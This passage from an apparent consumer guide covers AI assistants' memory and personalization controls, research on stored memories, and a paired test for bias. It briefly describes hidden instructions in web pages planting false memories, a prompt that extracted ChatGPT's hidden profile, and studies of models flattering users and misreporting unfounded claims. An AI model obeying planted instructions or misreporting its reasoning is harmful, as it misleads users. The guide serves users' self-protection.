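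Users can even have the assistant take a different stance on facts if they ask for it explicitly, though the hard rules still apply. OpenAI allows this because an explicit request keeps the shift visible.

Other instructions are less clear, such as "I'm a libertarian economist, so skip the usual objections." The user explicitly asks the model to leave something out, but may not realize how one-sided the result will be. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having obvious answers, which leaves the model and its users with little guidance on difficult cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. A model that is good at inferring intentions will also be good at guessing which answer would please the user, so it must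 follow the rule against acting on that guess even though OpenAI is deliberately training the skill behind it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the rules in the Model Spec, so Claude's response to a request for a slanted answer probably depends more on its judgement. Anthropic invites such requests within limits. Its help page lists "roles or perspectives Claude should adopt" among the things that project instructions can define.

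A project or a single chat is also the best place to ask for answers with a particular slant, because custom instructions carry over to later chats. Under the Model Spec, as KIberblick describes it, a model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, but a request placed in custom instructions is already a lasting one. Someone who asked there for a libertarian voice in July, to prepare for a debate, may have forgotten about it by December, when they ask how a new tax will affect them.

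### A sample set of instructions

The following set suits the founder. It has about 600 characters, so it fits within ChatGPT's limit for free accounts.

- "I have no training in accounting, so explain financial terms." This is the only fact about the user in the set. It affects the level of the explanation and gives no hint of which verdict would be welcome.
- "Use what you know about me to judge what is practical for me, not to guess which answer I would like." The savings and the rent stay in use. The model still sees the founder's hopes, so the line is a request like any other.
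- "When I ask whether a plan or piece of work is good, start with your verdict and the main reason for it." A verdict at the top is harder to bury under compliments, and the reason gives the founder something to check.
- "On contested questions, give the best case for each main position before weighing the evidence." The founder gets the opposing arguments without having to declare a side.
- "If you find no serious problem, say so. Do not add objections for the sake of balance." Without this line, the request for a verdict could turn into a habit of finding fault.
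- "If I disagree, change your conclusion only for a new fact or argument, and tell me which one." This is for the moment when the founder insists that friends love the recipes. It lets the model give way to a supplier's actual quote but not to persistence.
- "If something from an earlier chat affects your answer, name it." The model may miss an influence or leave it out, so silence doesn't prove that there was none. When it does name something, the founder can ask the question again without it.

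ChatGPT doesn't apply custom instructions in an Unpersonalized temporary chat, so a founder who asks for a fresh opinion there should paste in the lines about method along with the description of the plan.

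## Controls in Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and other assistants

The founder of the meal-kit company may use other assistants instead of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Microsoft offers Copilot in Windows, Meta has built Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Apple released a rebuilt Siri in 2026. Some alternatives handle personal information in ways that none of the three largest products do. For example, Meta AI draws on what people watch on social media, and DeepSeek apparently has no memory.

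### Microsoft Copilot

On 18 August 2026, Microsoft began moving users with personal accounts to a new app that combines Copilot with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it warned that some features might be missing for a while. Many guides to Copilot's privacy settings describe the old app.

Copilot saves memories by default. Microsoft gives conflicting descriptions of how this works for people with Microsoft 365 accounts. In one, Copilot asks before it saves something that seems important. In another, from February 2026, it saves key information automatically. In the new app, personal users can open the list of saved memories under Settings > Personalization and delete them individually or all at once.

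Microsoft describes Copilot's "Saved memories" switch as a way to turn off the assistant's ability to save memories. Existing memories stay until the user deletes them. The description leaves unclear whether Copilot still reads them when the switch is off, so users who want to be sure it doesn't have to delete them. According to Microsoft, turning off personalization in the older app made Copilot forget its memories, so people who remember that version may think they have erased a profile that still exists.

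Copilot also has a setting called "One shared experience" that lets it use people's activity in the search engine Bing, the Edge browser and the news site MSN. The older app had a similar switch, "Microsoft usage data", which BGR recommended turning off in *You Should Disable This Invasive New Microsoft Feature Right Now*. If the founder has been searching Bing for commercial kitchens, Copilot may have information about the plan before the founder mentions it.

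Copilot chats can also personalize Bing, Edge and MSN. Someone who checks Copilot's answer on Bing may therefore get results shaped by the same conversation. Turning off the setting in Copilot doesn't stop this everywhere, because Edge has its own control and the Microsoft privacy dashboard has others for Bing and MSN.

Microsoft 365 accounts also have a "Chat history" switch, which controls what Copilot infers from old conversations. Turning it off deletes these inferences, but Microsoft keeps them on its systems for 30 days and restores them if the user turns the switch back on within that time. Custom instructions have a separate switch, according to Microsoft.

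In the older consumer app, Microsoft designed Copilot not to personalize answers by age, gender, race, health or politics, apart from an optional health feature. Microsoft filtered such content out of past conversations even when personalization was on. Its privacy page for the new app doesn't repeat this promise.

Copilot has a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates memory, though an employer's IT administrator may be able to read it. Microsoft's February instructions for opening one cover only work and school accounts. People with personal accounts could try using Copilot without signing in, because the older app didn't personalize answers for signed-out users. The current app may differ. ConductAtlas (2026) found that between Microsoft's July and September privacy statements, a sentence about personalizing from conversation history changed from "signed-in users in some markets" to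 "users in some markets". This may be only a change in wording.

### Meta AI and the social profile

Meta AI can use information that the user never gave to an assistant, as well as details from chats. Memory began rolling out to one-to-one conversations on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). RetailWire reported at the time that users can ask Meta AI to remember something and that it also picks out details by itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the example of Meta AI remembering, for bedtime stories, that his daughters love mermaids. Memory did not draw on what people wrote in group chats.

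Meta AI also draws on data from Meta's social networks. Meta says it will personalize conversations using the age and gender in a user's profile, along with interests it infers from the posts and ads the user views and how they interact with them. Meta AI also uses the user's location, which Meta works out from device settings or activity in its apps. In an example from RetailWire, Meta AI might combine a music video someone watched on Instagram with their home town on Facebook to recommend a nearby concert.

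This helps with concerts but is more of a problem when the founder asks whether to resign after a winter of watching videos by people who quit their jobs and got rich. Meta AI could infer an enthusiasm for start-ups from the videos alone, even if the founder had never discussed the plan with any assistant. The inference could also be wrong, since people watch videos by politicians they dislike and click on ads by accident.

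Users can disconnect some of this:

- They can delete details that Meta AI has remembered from chats.
- They can limit the location information available to Meta AI, although activity in Meta's apps may still suggest where they are.
- They can probably keep the memories of two accounts apart by not linking them. Meta shares remembered details between accounts in the same Accounts Center, its hub for managing several Meta accounts together.

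Age, gender and inferred interests are much harder to remove. RetailWire, citing TechCrunch, reported in January 2025 that users could not opt out of Meta AI using data from across Meta's platforms. Meta may have added an option since then, but it still states on an undated help page that it will use this information. Deleting every remembered detail would not remove the interests, because Meta would keep inferring them from the user's activity on Facebook and Instagram.

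It is unclear how much a social profile changes Meta AI's answers. The student study gives little reason to worry about gender alone. But inferred interests are more similar to the stored opinions and self-images that distorted answers in other experiments, and users can't easily find out which interests Meta AI has used.

A private chat would help only if it excluded the user's social profile as well as the remembered details, and it is unclear whether Meta AI offers such a chat. Users who want an assessment of their own plans, or who have a question about politics, are better off with an assistant whose personalization they can turn off.

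### Grok

Most of the detailed information about memory in Grok, xAI's assistant, dates from the feature's launch. MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* reported on 17 April 2025 that memory was in beta on Grok's website and mobile apps. The feature was not available in the EU or the UK, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*.

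At that time, users could see what Grok had remembered from their conversations, delete individual memories and turn the feature off under Data Controls. Maginative's *xAI Upgrades Grok with Personalized Memory and Custom Workspaces* called memory "optional", which could mean that it was off by default or only that users could turn it off. Grok also gained Workspaces, which keep chats and files on one topic together and have their own custom instructions, much like projects in ChatGPT or Claude.

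Users open Grok's private mode, Private Chat, with a ghost-shaped icon. xAI keeps these conversations out of the visible history and deletes them within 30 days. It has not made clear whether a Private Chat can still use what Grok remembers from other conversations, so cautious users can turn memory off before opening one.

### Memories listed beside the answer

Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, has separate switches for memories and previous searches, which other companies often combine. When the user turns either off, Perplexity stops using that source in future answers, a clearer commitment than Microsoft makes for saved memories. But turning memory off doesn't erase anything, and a memory can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from.

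Perplexity's incognito mode doesn't use memories or previous searches, and questions asked in it are never saved to memory. People who aren't signed in don't need it because their conversations are anonymous by default, according to *Account & Settings*, a Perplexity help page by Gomez.

Perplexity also lists the memories and previous searches it used for an answer alongside the web pages in its sources. If the founder asks how often new food companies fail and sees "wants to start a meal-kit company" in the list, they have good reason to ask again in incognito mode. The list can't show how the memory affected the answer, which may have gained a useful detail or made the failure rate sound less alarming.

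Subscribers to Perplexity's expensive Max plans may have a second memory, called Brain. It serves Perplexity Computer, its tool for longer tasks, and collects information about the user's projects, contacts and files. According to Supermemory, a company that makes memory software, Brain was a research preview in October 2026. Perplexity's ordinary search didn't use it, and Brain ignored incognito sessions.

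The French company Mistral AI also promises to show users which memories its assistant uses, with a link to where each one came from. The assistant, now called Vibe, was formerly Le Chat, according to Mistral AI. It saves useful information automatically and offers an incognito chat. Users can read, edit and delete their memories, and here too turning memory off leaves the stored ones in place, according to Mistral AI.

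Mistral may have differed from its larger rivals by leaving memory off by default. Briefly's *Mistral AI's Le Chat can now remember your conversations* quotes a report from the launch that Mistral's documentation described Memories as opt-in. An opt-in assistant keeps no profile of people who never open the settings, but someone who would gladly have it remember an allergy may not know that the option exists. According to Mistral AI, it merged Vibe's chat and work modes on 22 September, so the default may have changed and users may want to check their current setting.

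Once memory is on, Vibe stores health information more readily than Claude does. According to Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?*, it may store a peanut allergy so that it can leave peanuts out of recipes, though it is designed not to remember social security numbers or banking data. Storing health information is sensible for meal planning, but someone discussing a psychiatric diagnosis may not want it remembered.

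### Siri's privacy and what it leaves open

Siri AI, Apple's new version of Siri, can search the user's messages, emails and photos, as Apple (2026) announced in June. It can also use whatever is on the screen. On a phone, that access may reveal more about the user's life than a year of ChatGPT chats would.

Apple's main protection limits who else can see the user's personal data. Siri's models run on the device or on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests that need more computing power. Apple says that personal data handled by those servers is "not stored nor made accessible to Apple or anyone else". Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that outside researchers can inspect the servers. According to the same article, a layer called the "system orchestrator" assembles Siri's context from an index of the user's content,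 the information on the screen and tools for acting inside apps.

Processing on the device protects the user from the company and from anyone who breaks into its systems, but it doesn't stop personal information from influencing an answer. If the founder asks Siri whether the business is a good idea, and Siri finds a message to a friend that reads "I was born to do this", the message can bias the answer in the founder's favour whether it is processed on a phone or on a server.

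Looking things up when needed may still have an advantage over storing summarized memories, which can lose corrections made in a conversation. An original email thread includes the friend's doubts as well as the founder's hopes, if the search returns the whole thread. It is unclear whether Siri also keeps a separate list of facts about the user.

The Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud. The "Keep Conversations" setting lets users keep them forever, for a year or for 30 days, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*. Choosing 30 days limits the record of conversations, but Siri can still search years of messages and photos.

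Before the new Siri was released, Cult of Mac reported that Apple would limit its memory more tightly than rivals do, and predicted that its answers might suffer. The same article wrongly claimed that ChatGPT users can't delete individual chats. In the EU, Apple is leaving the new Siri out of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and watchOS 27, but people there can use it on Macs and the Vision Pro.

### DeepSeek and Alexa+

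The closing table leaves out DeepSeek and Alexa+ for lack of a current official description of their memory controls.

DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, appears to have no memory, custom instructions or memory settings, according to MemoryPlugin's *DeepSeek Forgets Everything. Here's How to Fix That*. MemoryPlugin says DeepSeek saves old chats in the user's history but doesn't read them in a new one. MemoryPlugin sells a way to add memory, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but users can check DeepSeek's settings themselves.

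If so, every new DeepSeek chat provides the isolation that users of other assistants need a special mode to get. But DeepSeek users have to repeat their preferences each time and may forget an important fact. Keeping a short text file of facts to paste into each chat would solve most of this.

Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's voice assistant, remembers personal details, according to Home Technology Review (2025). Users can review and delete recordings, transcripts and typed requests (Amazon, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*), as well as files they have uploaded (Amazon, *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+*). They can't delete their voice history by asking Alexa+ (Amazon, *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*) and have to use the app or the website. Deleting a recording may not delete what Alexa+ learned from it.

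### The other assistants side by side

"Unclear" marks points for which no reliable description was available.

| Assistant and date | Memory on by default? | What feeds it | What the user can see and change | Private mode | Custom instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, personal accounts (app of August 2026) | Yes | Chats; activity in Bing, Edge and MSN | View and delete memories; turning saving off keeps them | Temporary chat reads no memory, but the steps are only for work and school accounts (February 2026) | Yes, with a switch, on Microsoft 365 accounts |
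| Meta AI (undated help pages; reports from January 2025) | Apparently yes | Chats; age, gender, location and interests from Meta's apps | Delete remembered details; no opt-out from social data reported in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok (April 2025; Private Chat undated) | Unclear | Past chats | View and delete memories; turn memory off | Private Chat; unclear whether it reads memory | Yes, in Workspaces |
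| Perplexity (undated; Brain October 2026) | Unclear | Chats and previous searches; Brain also uses files and connected tools | View and delete memories; separate switches for memories and searches | Incognito reads neither memories nor previous searches | Unclear |
| Vibe, formerly Le Chat (before the September merger) | Opt-in, according to a secondhand report from the launch | Chats | View, edit and delete memories; turning memory off keeps them | Incognito chat; unclear what it reads | Unclear |
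| Siri AI (June 2026; conversation setting from iOS 27) | Unclear | Messages, emails, photos and the screen | Revisit conversations; delete them automatically after 30 days or a year | Unclear | Unclear |

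## Checking what the assistant knows and whether it changed the answer

A user who leaves memory on can check what it does most quickly by reading what the assistant has stored and then looking at the sources it shows with an answer. But neither shows whether the answer would have been different without memory. To find that out, the user has to ask the same question with memory on and with it off, then compare the answers.

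### Reading the stored profile

Claude offers the most complete view of what it remembers, if Anthropic's description is right. In November 2026, Anthropic told users that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the settings and is included in a data export. Users can check the list against the export. Old chats aren't on the list, although Claude can search them on paid plans.

ChatGPT's memory summary covers less. OpenAI said in October 2026 that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If it means sensitive details, the summary leaves out what many users would most want to check. OpenAI suggested in June that users "just chat with the model" about anything the summary doesn't cover.

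Gemini's Memory summary, new in November 2026, has a history of changes, which should help users notice entries added since they last looked. According to Ellis, the summary also includes information from connected apps and can look sparse for the first few days after the user turns Memory on.

In a chat in Afrikaans, Ellis asked Gemini to remember two cats, and the cats appeared in the summary in English. After Ellis removed them, Gemini could no longer report how many cats there were, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats. Anyone can run the same test on any assistant with a harmless detail. If the assistant can report the detail in a new chat but the summary doesn't show it, the summary is incomplete.

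When reading a profile, it helps to separate what the user said from what the assistant concluded. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them three facts about each of 150 invented users and setting tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, a separate judging model classified 35% to 49% of the claims about the user as stereotypes or inventions. The share was 27% for the gift task, where the models could use a stated hobby, and 58% for the apartment task, where they had no information about the apartment.

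Such guesses can accumulate in memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5 stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for the first time. Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to retain earlier attributes, which inflated the growth, but the pilot still suggests that entries such as "is a natural entrepreneur" are worth checking.

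Outsiders have also planted false entries in assistants' memories, typically by hiding an instruction in a web page or document that the assistant reads for the user. The assistant then stores the outsider's text as if the user had supplied it. Warning signs include an entry that recommends a company or product the user has never mentioned, or a standing instruction the user doesn't recognize. Deleting the entry may not be enough if the chat that produced it is still in the history.

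### 2,050 memories from real ChatGPT accounts

The best evidence of what ChatGPT stores about ordinary people comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by Dash and colleagues. OpenAI doesn't give researchers access to users' memories, so they recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants used their right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request copies of their data, then donated the files. Most were in Europe and the US, and all had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

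The files recorded each time ChatGPT used an internal tool called "bio", which writes and deletes saved memories. Dash and colleagues searched for this tool's messages and matched each one to the user's message just before it. They recovered 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants. Of these, 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request, and they came from only 25 people.

OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, so the other 96% are not in themselves a breach. But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the 2,050 entries contained what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Health was the most common subject, with entries for 35% of participants. The whole dataset had only 84 requests, so even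 if every one had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved dozens of these roughly 140 entries unasked.

A larger share of entries, 28%, contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. That includes names, which appeared in 41% of those entries and are rarely sensitive, so the 7% is a better measure of sensitivity. Both figures are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

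For anyone worried about slanted answers, the psychological entries matter more, because knowing what users want could help an assistant tell them what they want to hear. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of entries described a mental state. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, and far fewer recorded an emotion. One user had "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life", which would also fit the founder's profile. Other entries recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends, and that another relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

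Most of the entries seem accurate. With the user's full history available, GPT-4o rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had said and 14% as reasonable inferences. It found little support for another 5% and none for 4%. Some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see, but others overstated what the user had said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right and harmless, but the same kind of inference could record a question about quitting a job as a plan to quit.

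The paper's headline accuracy figure, 84%, is weaker than it looks. It is the share of words in a memory that also occur somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories, so a mistaken memory can make a later one look well supported. When Dash and colleagues compared memories only with the messages that triggered them, the overlap was 47%.

All of this concerns the older list of saved memories. Dreaming draws on many conversations at once, so a researcher may no longer be able to match each memory to a single message. One of the paper's experiments hints at what a system that reads everything could collect. Dash and colleagues had open models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on every message, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, and the share of memories with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

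They also tested making questions less personal as a remedy. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" For 36 questions that had produced memories, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as revealing less about the user, and human annotators found about nine in ten of the new answers as useful as the old. The researchers didn't report whether ChatGPT still saved a memory from the reworded questions. Still, rewording takes little effort, and impersonal questions also leave less room for flattery in the answer.

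### The profile Willison printed

A list of saved memories can be accurate and still show only part of what the model reads. The programmer Simon Willison discovered this soon after OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all past chats in April 2025. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), he describes uploading a photo of a dog called Cleo and asking ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives.

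The same feature spoiled Willison's test of how well a model could work out where a photo had been taken. He realized that the model could infer from his previous chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start again. Without the earlier sign, he might have attributed its answer to great skill at recognizing landscapes.

He then used another user's prompt to ask ChatGPT to print everything under four headings, word for word. The reply was a long profile that he had never seen in his settings. It covered his programming interests, his research on the energy use of AI, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans, and his habit of checking calculations and asking for other sources. It also listed his account's age in weeks, his average message length, and how many recent messages had "good interaction quality" (30) and "bad interaction quality" (9).

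A model can invent text when someone asks it to print its instructions, but this profile was probably real. It included the exact version of the software on Willison's phone, which people don't normally mention in a chat. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose investigation Willison cites, also concluded that ChatGPT inserted a regularly updated summary of past conversations into each new chat.

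Willison found the profile more sensible than he had feared. Occasional silly conversations, such as one in which ChatGPT played a Russian walrus, had not dominated it. He still objected to having no control over the profile.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, and the memory summary now shows users some of what Willison had to extract with a trick. His 2025 conclusion that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing later ones may be out of date. By October 2026, OpenAI listed archived chats among the places where users should remove information they want ChatGPT to forget.

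### What a particular answer used

A profile shows what the assistant could use. ChatGPT also has a Sources panel, which may appear below a reply that used personal context. It can show which past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails contributed to the reply. Users can open an item, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

An item listed in Sources is good evidence that ChatGPT had it in context, but OpenAI warns that the panel "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Suppose the founder asks about failure rates for food companies. If Sources lists a chat from March about "the thing I was meant to do", it makes sense to ask again in a clean chat. If it lists nothing, the founder still doesn't know whether ChatGPT wrote the answer without the profile. The panel also disappears when the user shares a conversation by link, so a friend who reads the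 answer can't see that it drew on the user's private history.

Claude shows its searches of past chats and links to what it found, but Anthropic describes no similar marker for memories stored under Topics. Claude users can see everything in memory but not which entries affected a reply. ChatGPT users can see only part of what is in memory and only some of what affected a reply.

Google makes a looser commitment. Its undated product page, *Personal Intelligence*, says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it took from connected sources. If it doesn't, users can ask.

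Even a complete list of sources can't show how each item affected the answer. Sources might list both the founder's savings and a remark about destiny, though only one of them may have influenced the recommendation.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Google and OpenAI both encourage users to ask the model such questions. When memory reached Gemini's free users in February 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) suggested asking "Did you use any info from past chats". In November, Ellis found that Gemini gave inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers when asked what it remembers.

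Questions about why the model gave an answer are harder still. The model has no log of how much each passage in the context window contributed, so it rereads the conversation and writes a plausible explanation. If the founder asks, "Did my enthusiasm influence you?", the model may answer no because a fair-minded adviser would, or yes because the question suggests it.

Sun and colleagues measured how inaccurate such self-assessment can be. After each task, 12 models reviewed their replies and marked the claims about the user that they judged unfounded. Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its claims, while an outside judge marked 49%. Kimi-K2.5 marked 58%, compared with the judge's 43%. The models that reported the fewest unfounded claims tended to make the most, although the pattern is uncertain with so few models. The experiment tested whether models could spot invented details about users, which should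 be easier than identifying the causes of their own answers.

Self-reports can still be useful. Most of the models were fairly good at identifying which of their own replies contained more invented material. When the researchers asked them directly to list what they could infer about the user and link each point to evidence, the judge found errors in fewer than 5% of the inferences. So a user will probably learn more from asking "List what you are assuming about me and quote where I said it" than from asking "Are you biased?"

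*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can explain their own decisions. Each model edited a text in a way meant to change its decision about it, and the researchers checked whether the decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits came closer to what humans would pick out but changed the decision less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing while describing the model's decision less accurately.

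A model's explanation of its answer is best treated as a lead to check. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that the sign matched the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The profile he printed later did include the town. If an assistant tells the founder that it considered their commitment to the business, the founder can ask again in a chat without that information to see whether the answer changes.

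### Setting up a paired test

Asking again once isn't enough, because a language model's output is partly random. The same question can get a yes in one chat and a no in the next, even if the memory hasn't changed.

Researchers who audited personalized web search in the 2010s faced a similar problem. Two people who typed the same words could get different results because the search engine was updating its index or had sent them to different data centres. The auditors therefore also ran each search from two identical accounts, and counted as personalization only the differences beyond those between the identical accounts. They kept the location the same and, because one search could affect the next, waited several minutes between searches. Some used real people's accounts, which had realistic histories, and some created accounts that differed in a single detail, to find out which details mattered.

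The method also works for assistants. The tester asks each question in one chat with memory and two clean chats, using a new chat for every question. The two clean runs serve the same purpose as the twin accounts, showing how much answers vary by chance. The model and its settings should stay the same, and it is best to alternate between the runs in case the company updates the product partway through.

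ChatGPT is the easiest of the three to test because a tester can compare Personalized and Unpersonalized temporary chats without adding anything to memory. A tester interested only in memory should first switch off custom instructions and plugins.

In Claude, the tester can compare an ordinary chat with one that has "Memory" turned off. The ordinary chats may add new memories that could affect later questions, so it helps to check Topics during the test and delete anything new. "Search and reference chats" should be off, or Claude may find its own earlier answers. Gemini is the hardest to test cleanly because the tester has to keep deleting the chats from both runs so they don't influence later ones.

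In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions that could be answered without knowing the user. They made sure that the stored conversations were on a related subject but didn't contain the answer. A home test needs the same kind of question, and the assistant should know the user's opinion on it without that opinion being evidence for the answer. One example is "How often do new food companies fail?" A question like "Can I afford to resign?" wouldn't work, because the answer should depend on the user's savings.

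Before the test, the tester should write down the user's view on each question and what will count as agreement. Someone else should then score the answers in random order without knowing which run they came from. A mention of the user's meal-kit plan will reveal which run a reply came from, so the tester should cut such phrases before scoring.

### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions in this way. The figures are invented. With memory, the assistant agrees with the user's view on 124 questions, or 62%. In the first clean run it agrees on 96, or 48%. Each question has two answers, so the tester can sort the pairs:

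| | Clean chat agrees | Clean chat doesn't agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat with memory agrees** | 84 | 40 | 124 |
| **Chat with memory doesn't agree** | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| **Total** | 96 | 104 | 200 |

In 148 pairs, the assistant took the same side both times, so only the other 52 help show whether memory made a difference. If it made none, these answers would have changed only by chance, and about 26 should have gone each way. The assistant agreed with the user only when memory was on in 40 pairs, and only when it was off in 12.

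McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how uneven that split is. The tester subtracts one number from the other, squares the result and divides it by their sum:

(40 − 12)² ÷ (40 + 12) = 28² ÷ 52 = 784 ÷ 52 ≈ 15.1

If memory had no effect, the result would exceed 3.84 in about one test in 20 and reach 15.1 or more in about one in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation. Memory raised agreement by an estimated 14 percentage points (28 questions in 200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21 points.

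As a check, the tester compares the two clean runs. Suppose the assistant agrees with the user on 98 questions in the second run, with 14 answers agreeing only in the first clean run and 16 only in the second. Thirty answers changed under identical conditions, so many of the changes in the first comparison may also be due to chance. But the changes between the clean runs nearly cancel out, and McNemar's statistic is only 2² ÷ 30, or about 0.13. If the clean runs had differed as much as the runs with and without memory, the tester would have reason to suspect a fault in the test, such as a model update or a scorer who changed standards partway through.

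### What the result can't show

The 14 points measure agreement with the user, who may be right or wrong, so the tester needs the correct answers to find out whether memory made the assistant's answers worse. Memory did harm if the user was mistaken on most of the 40 questions where the answer changed in their favour. If the user was mostly right, memory corrected the model, as happened in some of the published experiments. Questions of value may have no correct answer, and for those the test shows only that the assistant leans toward the view of whoever is asking.

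The tester also cannot attribute the shift in any one of the 40 answers to memory. Sixteen answers moved toward the user between the two clean runs, when nothing had changed, so some of the 40 would probably have moved without memory.

The test covers everything in memory at once. To learn which part matters, a tester can remove one item and repeat the run, or copy the design of Wang and colleagues, who gave each model the same question with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. Outsiders can do this with a bare model because they control the whole context window. In a commercial product, they can only change the settings and hope they work as the company describes.

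A result also applies only to the account, product and set of questions tested. Answers to questions on the same topic tend to be correlated, so 200 questions about ten topics provide less information than 200 about separate topics. The confidence interval above does not account for this. The comparison cannot detect flattery that occurs in both runs.

A test that finds no difference may have been too small. With 20 questions and the same proportions, about four answers would change in the user's favour and one against. A split at least that uneven happens by chance in three tests out of eight. The full version takes 600 chats, so it is better suited to a university or a consumer organization.

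### A shorter test for one decision

With one question and perhaps half an hour, the founder can use the neutral description of the plan to ask for a verdict five times in chats with memory and five times in clean ones. If all five chats with memory approve and none of the clean ones do, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 such tests. If four chats with memory and two clean ones approve, the founder has learned almost nothing, because a gap at least that large would come up by chance about half the time. The reasons may still be useful, as a clean chat may have raised a drawback that the others left out.

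The founder can also check for missing options, which a count of verdicts won't reveal. For each of 100 requests for advice, Wang and colleagues pooled the suggestions that models gave to different users, about 20 per request. They then marked which suggestions would suit a particular user and sampled each personalized reply 20 times to see which suitable ones never appeared. The founder can do this on a small scale by asking, "What are the alternatives to resigning now?" in several clean chats and merging the lists. If "ask for a four-day week and test the recipes on Fridays" appears in most of the clean chats but in none of the chats with memory, the profile may be steering the assistant away from it.

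## Deletion, model training and advertising

Suppose the founder asks an assistant whether someone with epilepsy may drive a delivery van, and mentions having had it since they were 19. A week later they regret sharing this and delete the chat. The diagnosis may remain in the assistant's memory, in a hospital letter the founder uploaded, or in an email account the assistant can search. The company may also keep a copy of the chat for another month or, in some cases, for years.

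### Removing the diagnosis from ChatGPT

ChatGPT can keep the diagnosis both in the chat and in a separately stored memory, so the founder has to delete both to remove it. The memory can remain after the chat is deleted, and if the founder deletes only the memory, ChatGPT can recreate it from the chat.

The founder can delete the entry from the older list of saved memories. The newer summary may not show it, so deleting every visible mention there isn't enough. The hospital letter may also be in a project or ChatGPT's file library, and a copy in Gmail remains available to ChatGPT until the founder deletes the email or disconnects the account.

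The "Don't mention this again" button suits users who don't want to read about their condition whenever they plan a holiday, but it doesn't delete anything.

To check the result, the founder can ask "What do you know about my health?" in a Personalized temporary chat, which reads memory without adding to it. Asking "Do you still know about my epilepsy?" in an ordinary chat would put the diagnosis back into the history. If the answer leaves out the epilepsy, that is some evidence that the information is gone, but not proof.

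### Claude and Gemini

Claude doesn't save health information to memory by default, so a single mention of epilepsy should be stored only in the chat. If the founder has opted in to sensitive topics, Claude may also have saved it to memory, and Anthropic warns that deleting a chat doesn't remove memories made from it. The founder can delete the entry under Topics, or turn off sensitive topics, which removes all stored sensitive items. As of November 2026, users can delete individual memories only while memory is on, so the founder would need to delete the entry before pausing memory.

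The founder can also tell Claude in a chat to forget the diagnosis, but that creates another conversation about epilepsy that they have to delete too. Employees have less control because, if their company has set its own retention period for chats, that period can also apply to memories, and Claude may delete part of an old entry and keep the rest.

Google told users in October 2026 that deleting the chat in Gemini also stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers. Users can delete a single item, a day, a chosen period or everything under Settings & help > Activity, according to Google's July instructions. A note the founder explicitly asked Gemini to save is separate and stays until they delete it.

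Several other copies can survive:

- If the founder shared the chat through a public link, deleting the chat doesn't delete the link.
- If Gemini put a neurologist's appointment in Google Calendar, deleting the chat leaves the appointment there.
- When Gemini carries out longer tasks, it can save files on a remote computer, including sensitive details from connected apps. The founder has to clear these in the Task settings.
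- Documents added to a notebook are in Gemini Notebook, a separate Google service.

### What stays on the servers

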